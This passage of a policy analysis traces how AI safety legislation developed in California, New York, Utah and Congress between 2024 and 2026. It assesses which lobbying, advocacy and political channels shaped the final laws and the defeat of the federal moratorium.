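Newsom's fear for California's technology industry better explains the veto. Twelve days earlier, he told a conference that SB 1047 could have a chilling effect, and SB 53 required much less of companies. Lobbyists and Pelosi may have encouraged that fear, but California relies on technology companies for tax revenue, so he had reason to worry without them. He had also signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, so he wasn't against regulating AI in general.

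When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to help design something better. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group published a report recommending more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside checks on companies' claims. Wiener cited the report when he expanded SB 53 the next month. SB 1047 had already contained versions of all these ideas, so the experts mainly helped by showing which of them the governor might accept. They didn't get everything they recommended, since the final law dropped a July draft's requirement for outside audits from 2030.

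OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. The final law, SB 53, grants a small part of this request. It lets the state accept reports made under federal incident rules in place of those required by its own. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

The petitions and celebrity letters had no visible effect on either text. The employees may have helped keep the whistleblower protections, but the experts wanted those too. The safety groups supplied most of the ideas. The companies' opposition and Newsom's own worries about the economy probably removed the most demanding ones.

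### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes. Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores had written with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. In December Hochul reportedly proposed replacing almost all of its text with that of California's law. She signed the bill later that month after negotiations, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in early 2026.

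| | Legislature's text, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | Final New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
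| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office for frontier AI | No | No | Yes, in the financial regulator |

The companies got the two changes that mattered most to them, the removal of the release ban and much smaller fines. An industry alliance whose members include Meta and IBM had called the original bill unworkable. But Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office that can write further rules. More than 150 parents had written to Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged. She signed it with changes, and there's no evidence that their letter influenced her decision to sign.

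President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, signed on December 11, is another possible reason for the changes. A law that matched California's would be easier to defend, and Hochul said she wanted a common standard for the leading technology states. But companies had been asking for a common standard before the order. Neither the order nor Leading the Future's campaign against Bores stopped Hochul from signing. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in the primary, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself.

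California's law probably made the most difference. It gave Hochul a tested compromise that OpenAI and Anthropic could both accept, when she would otherwise have had to either sign a strict bill that companies hated or veto it. The safety groups behind SB 53 therefore influenced New York's law too, although their text replaced a stronger one.

### How the moratorium lost

The attempt to override state AI laws began in 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium. House Republicans put a ten-year version into the 2025 budget bill. It was the top priority for big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

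A budget bill can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes, but everything in it must directly affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, so that states would lose access to a $500 million fund if they regulated AI. Opponents now also warned that the wording put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk, which worried states with many rural voters. Axios reported in *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) that tying the ban to this money had backfired.

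As of June 27, most of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed the moratorium, and The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republicans among its strongest opponents: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If all 47 Democrats voted with those four, they would have exactly the 51 votes needed to remove it. Two days later Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and artists' rights, which would leave the opponents one vote short.

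Blackburn's exemptions covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A coalition of more than 130 groups replied that laws written to restrain AI burden it by design, so the exemptions might protect very little. Their statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of objections compiled by Cantwell's Democratic staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that even the ELVIS Act was at risk. That law, from Blackburn's home state of Tennessee, protects musicians from AI copies of their voices.

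On Monday, June 30, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, went on Steve Bannon's show to attack the compromise. Nguyen describes what followed in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Bannon phoned Blackburn that morning and promised her his audience's support if she backed out. At about 6 pm he told viewers that she had. She confirmed it at 8 pm, and an hour later she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, then joined them.

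Bannon knew about Blackburn's decision two hours before she announced it, so he clearly had access. It's less clear that he changed her mind, and her office disputes that he did. Davis says 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with senators. If all those contacts went to Republicans, each Republican office would have received only about 170.

In a press release (2025), Blackburn said the provision could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The first two concerns match the groups' warnings about the loophole. All three match complaints Davis made, although he listed them to Nguyen afterwards and may have been repeating Blackburn's words. Blackburn had worked on children's online safety for years, and about a month later she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee. The most likely explanation is that she had never liked the moratorium, the groups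 convinced her that the compromise didn't protect the laws she cared about, and Bannon and Davis made it safer for a Republican to abandon it.

Republican governors and attorneys general also made it safer for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium, because a senator could take the same position without seeming disloyal. In May, 40 attorneys general, including Republicans from Tennessee, Ohio and Utah, had asked Congress to drop the measure, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, later led a letter from 17 Republican governors. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that they praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' powers. The House still passed the moratorium over the attorneys general's objections,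 and the governors' letter didn't stop Blackburn from making her deal.

Davis also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to AP. Lobbyists expected Trump to endorse the compromise at 1 am, which would have pressured wavering Republicans, but he said nothing. He may have cared more about passing the budget bill by July 4. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House version without noticing the moratorium, was threatening to vote against any final bill that contained it.

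Cruz backed Blackburn's amendment once it was clear he would lose, and acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, which quotes The Hill. So nearly half of the 99 votes came from Republicans who had apparently been willing to keep the moratorium a day earlier. The contest was over one or two votes. Democrats supplied most of the votes that decided it, but they get less credit because nobody had to win them over that day.

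### Pressure without a new law

In November 2025, House Republicans tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. This time Trump publicly supported it. Sanders and two other Republican governors, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida, criticised the plan, as Justin reported for Bloomberg Government. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general also opposed it, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The attempt failed despite Trump's support, so his earlier silence may not have decided the July vote. But the comparison is imperfect, because the defence bill needed 60 Senate votes, including some from Democrats.

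Trump's executive order followed within weeks. Besides creating the task force to sue states, it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws. But a state legislator may drop a bill to avoid a fight with the White House, even if the order would not survive in court.

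White House opposition seems to have killed an AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety and child protection plans. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so defying the White House doesn't seem to have hurt him much with voters. His colleagues may still have been afraid to do so. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that fear of angering the White House was holding back similar bills in several Republican states.

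The effect of the pressure is harder to judge in states run by Democrats. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. But Governor Jared Polis had been doubtful about the original law since he signed it in 2024. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill even though a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

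### From a freeze to a floor

The White House published a more modest plan in March 2026. It still said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", but it would let them protect children and decide where data centres could go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told AP that the plan covered the main points that might stop a bill in Congress.

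Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. According to LawAI, Lori Trahan wrote that the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, and the override shrank over the next six months.

| Proposal | State laws it would override |
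|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Almost all AI laws, for ten years |
| Blackburn and Cruz's compromise, June 2025 | AI laws for five years, with exemptions that critics thought were too weak |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on how companies develop AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting |
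| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

The last version is "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states can be stricter.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the June draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, were among those that criticised the override. Ted Lieu and the other Democrats leading a House commission on AI said the draft couldn't serve as a basis for productive talks. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote against the three-year freeze. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran its advertisements against Trahan.

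The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills, partly because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider a single bill (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier companies became the FRONTIER Act. Its narrower override of state law was still aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

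The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required frontier companies that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years to publish safety plans and have outsiders audit them every year. Those that spent at least $10 billion would also have needed a licensed outside body to keep checking their safety measures. If that body found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have had 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could have suspended the model. A first suspension order could have lasted up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals only if the secretary found that the danger continued.

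The narrower clause appeared in July, so neither Jacob Coxon's resignation in September nor the midterms can explain it. The opposition in June plausibly caused it. Trahan announced the move to a floor on November 19, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers. The election is the most likely reason, because she no longer needed Republican votes to get a bill through the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was prepared to go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The safety groups had bet that waiting would bring a better deal, and on state laws it did, but they couldn't have known in June how large the Democrats' victory would be.

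By December 4, two more bills had followed the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
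- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let regulators require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, so each of these bills would still need at least four Republican votes and Trump's signature. Republicans could demand a stronger override in return.

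### Which channels changed the results

| Channel | Evidence that it mattered | Evidence that it did not | Confidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company letters and lobbying | Wiener changed SB 1047 after Anthropic's letter, and New York dropped its release ban | Microsoft and Meta lost their top priority in 2025 | High for wording, medium for the veto |
| Safety groups' draft laws | Parts of California's text appear in New York's law and the federal bills | The strictest duties in SB 1047 disappeared | High |
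| Child-safety groups | They attacked the loophole before Blackburn withdrew, and later federal plans spared child protection laws | Blackburn already cared about the issue, and Hochul changed the RAISE Act despite the parents' letter | Medium |
| Conservative activists | Bannon knew Blackburn's decision before the public did | Her office disputes that he persuaded her | Medium |
| Republican governors and attorneys general | They gave Republican senators a loyal way to object, twice | The House passed the moratorium and Blackburn made a deal anyway | Medium |
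| Individual senators | Blackburn could supply the 51st vote against the moratorium | Collins might have supplied it without her | High |
| White House pressure on states | Utah's bill died after the White House letter | Connecticut and New York passed laws anyway | Medium |
| California's members of Congress | Newsom's veto message shared one of their criticisms | Academics had made the same criticism | Low |
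| Petitions and employee letters | Whistleblower protections survived into SB 53 | Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and experts wanted the protections too | Low |

Small groups had their best-documented influence by supplying text for bills. For example, the federal drafts of June and July 2026 define a catastrophic risk with almost the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. A legislator who wants to act quickly can copy a definition that a state has already negotiated with companies. However, copying also spreads the compromises made in those negotiations. None of the later laws restored SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care.

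Joining unlikely allies probably had a larger effect, but that effect is harder to credit to any one group. If the moratorium had become law on July 1, 2025, California and New York might have lost federal money for enforcing the laws they signed later that year. Consumer and child-safety groups found the loophole, but they needed Republican votes, and Bannon, Davis and the governors could reach Republicans who ignored Democratic activists. Hawley and Paul opposed the moratorium for their own reasons, so the safety groups mostly joined this alliance rather than building it.

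Delay also helped the groups, partly by luck. In a protest that had little to do with AI, Democrats made Senate clerks read the 940-page budget bill aloud, which took 16 hours. The groups needed only about a day after Blackburn announced her deal to make their case against it.

The evidence is weakest for making a position politically risky for lawmakers. Bannon threatened Republicans who feared his audience, and few small groups have one like it. The advertisements against Trahan may have contributed to the narrower override in July, but unions, state lawmakers and her own Democratic colleagues were also objecting at the time.
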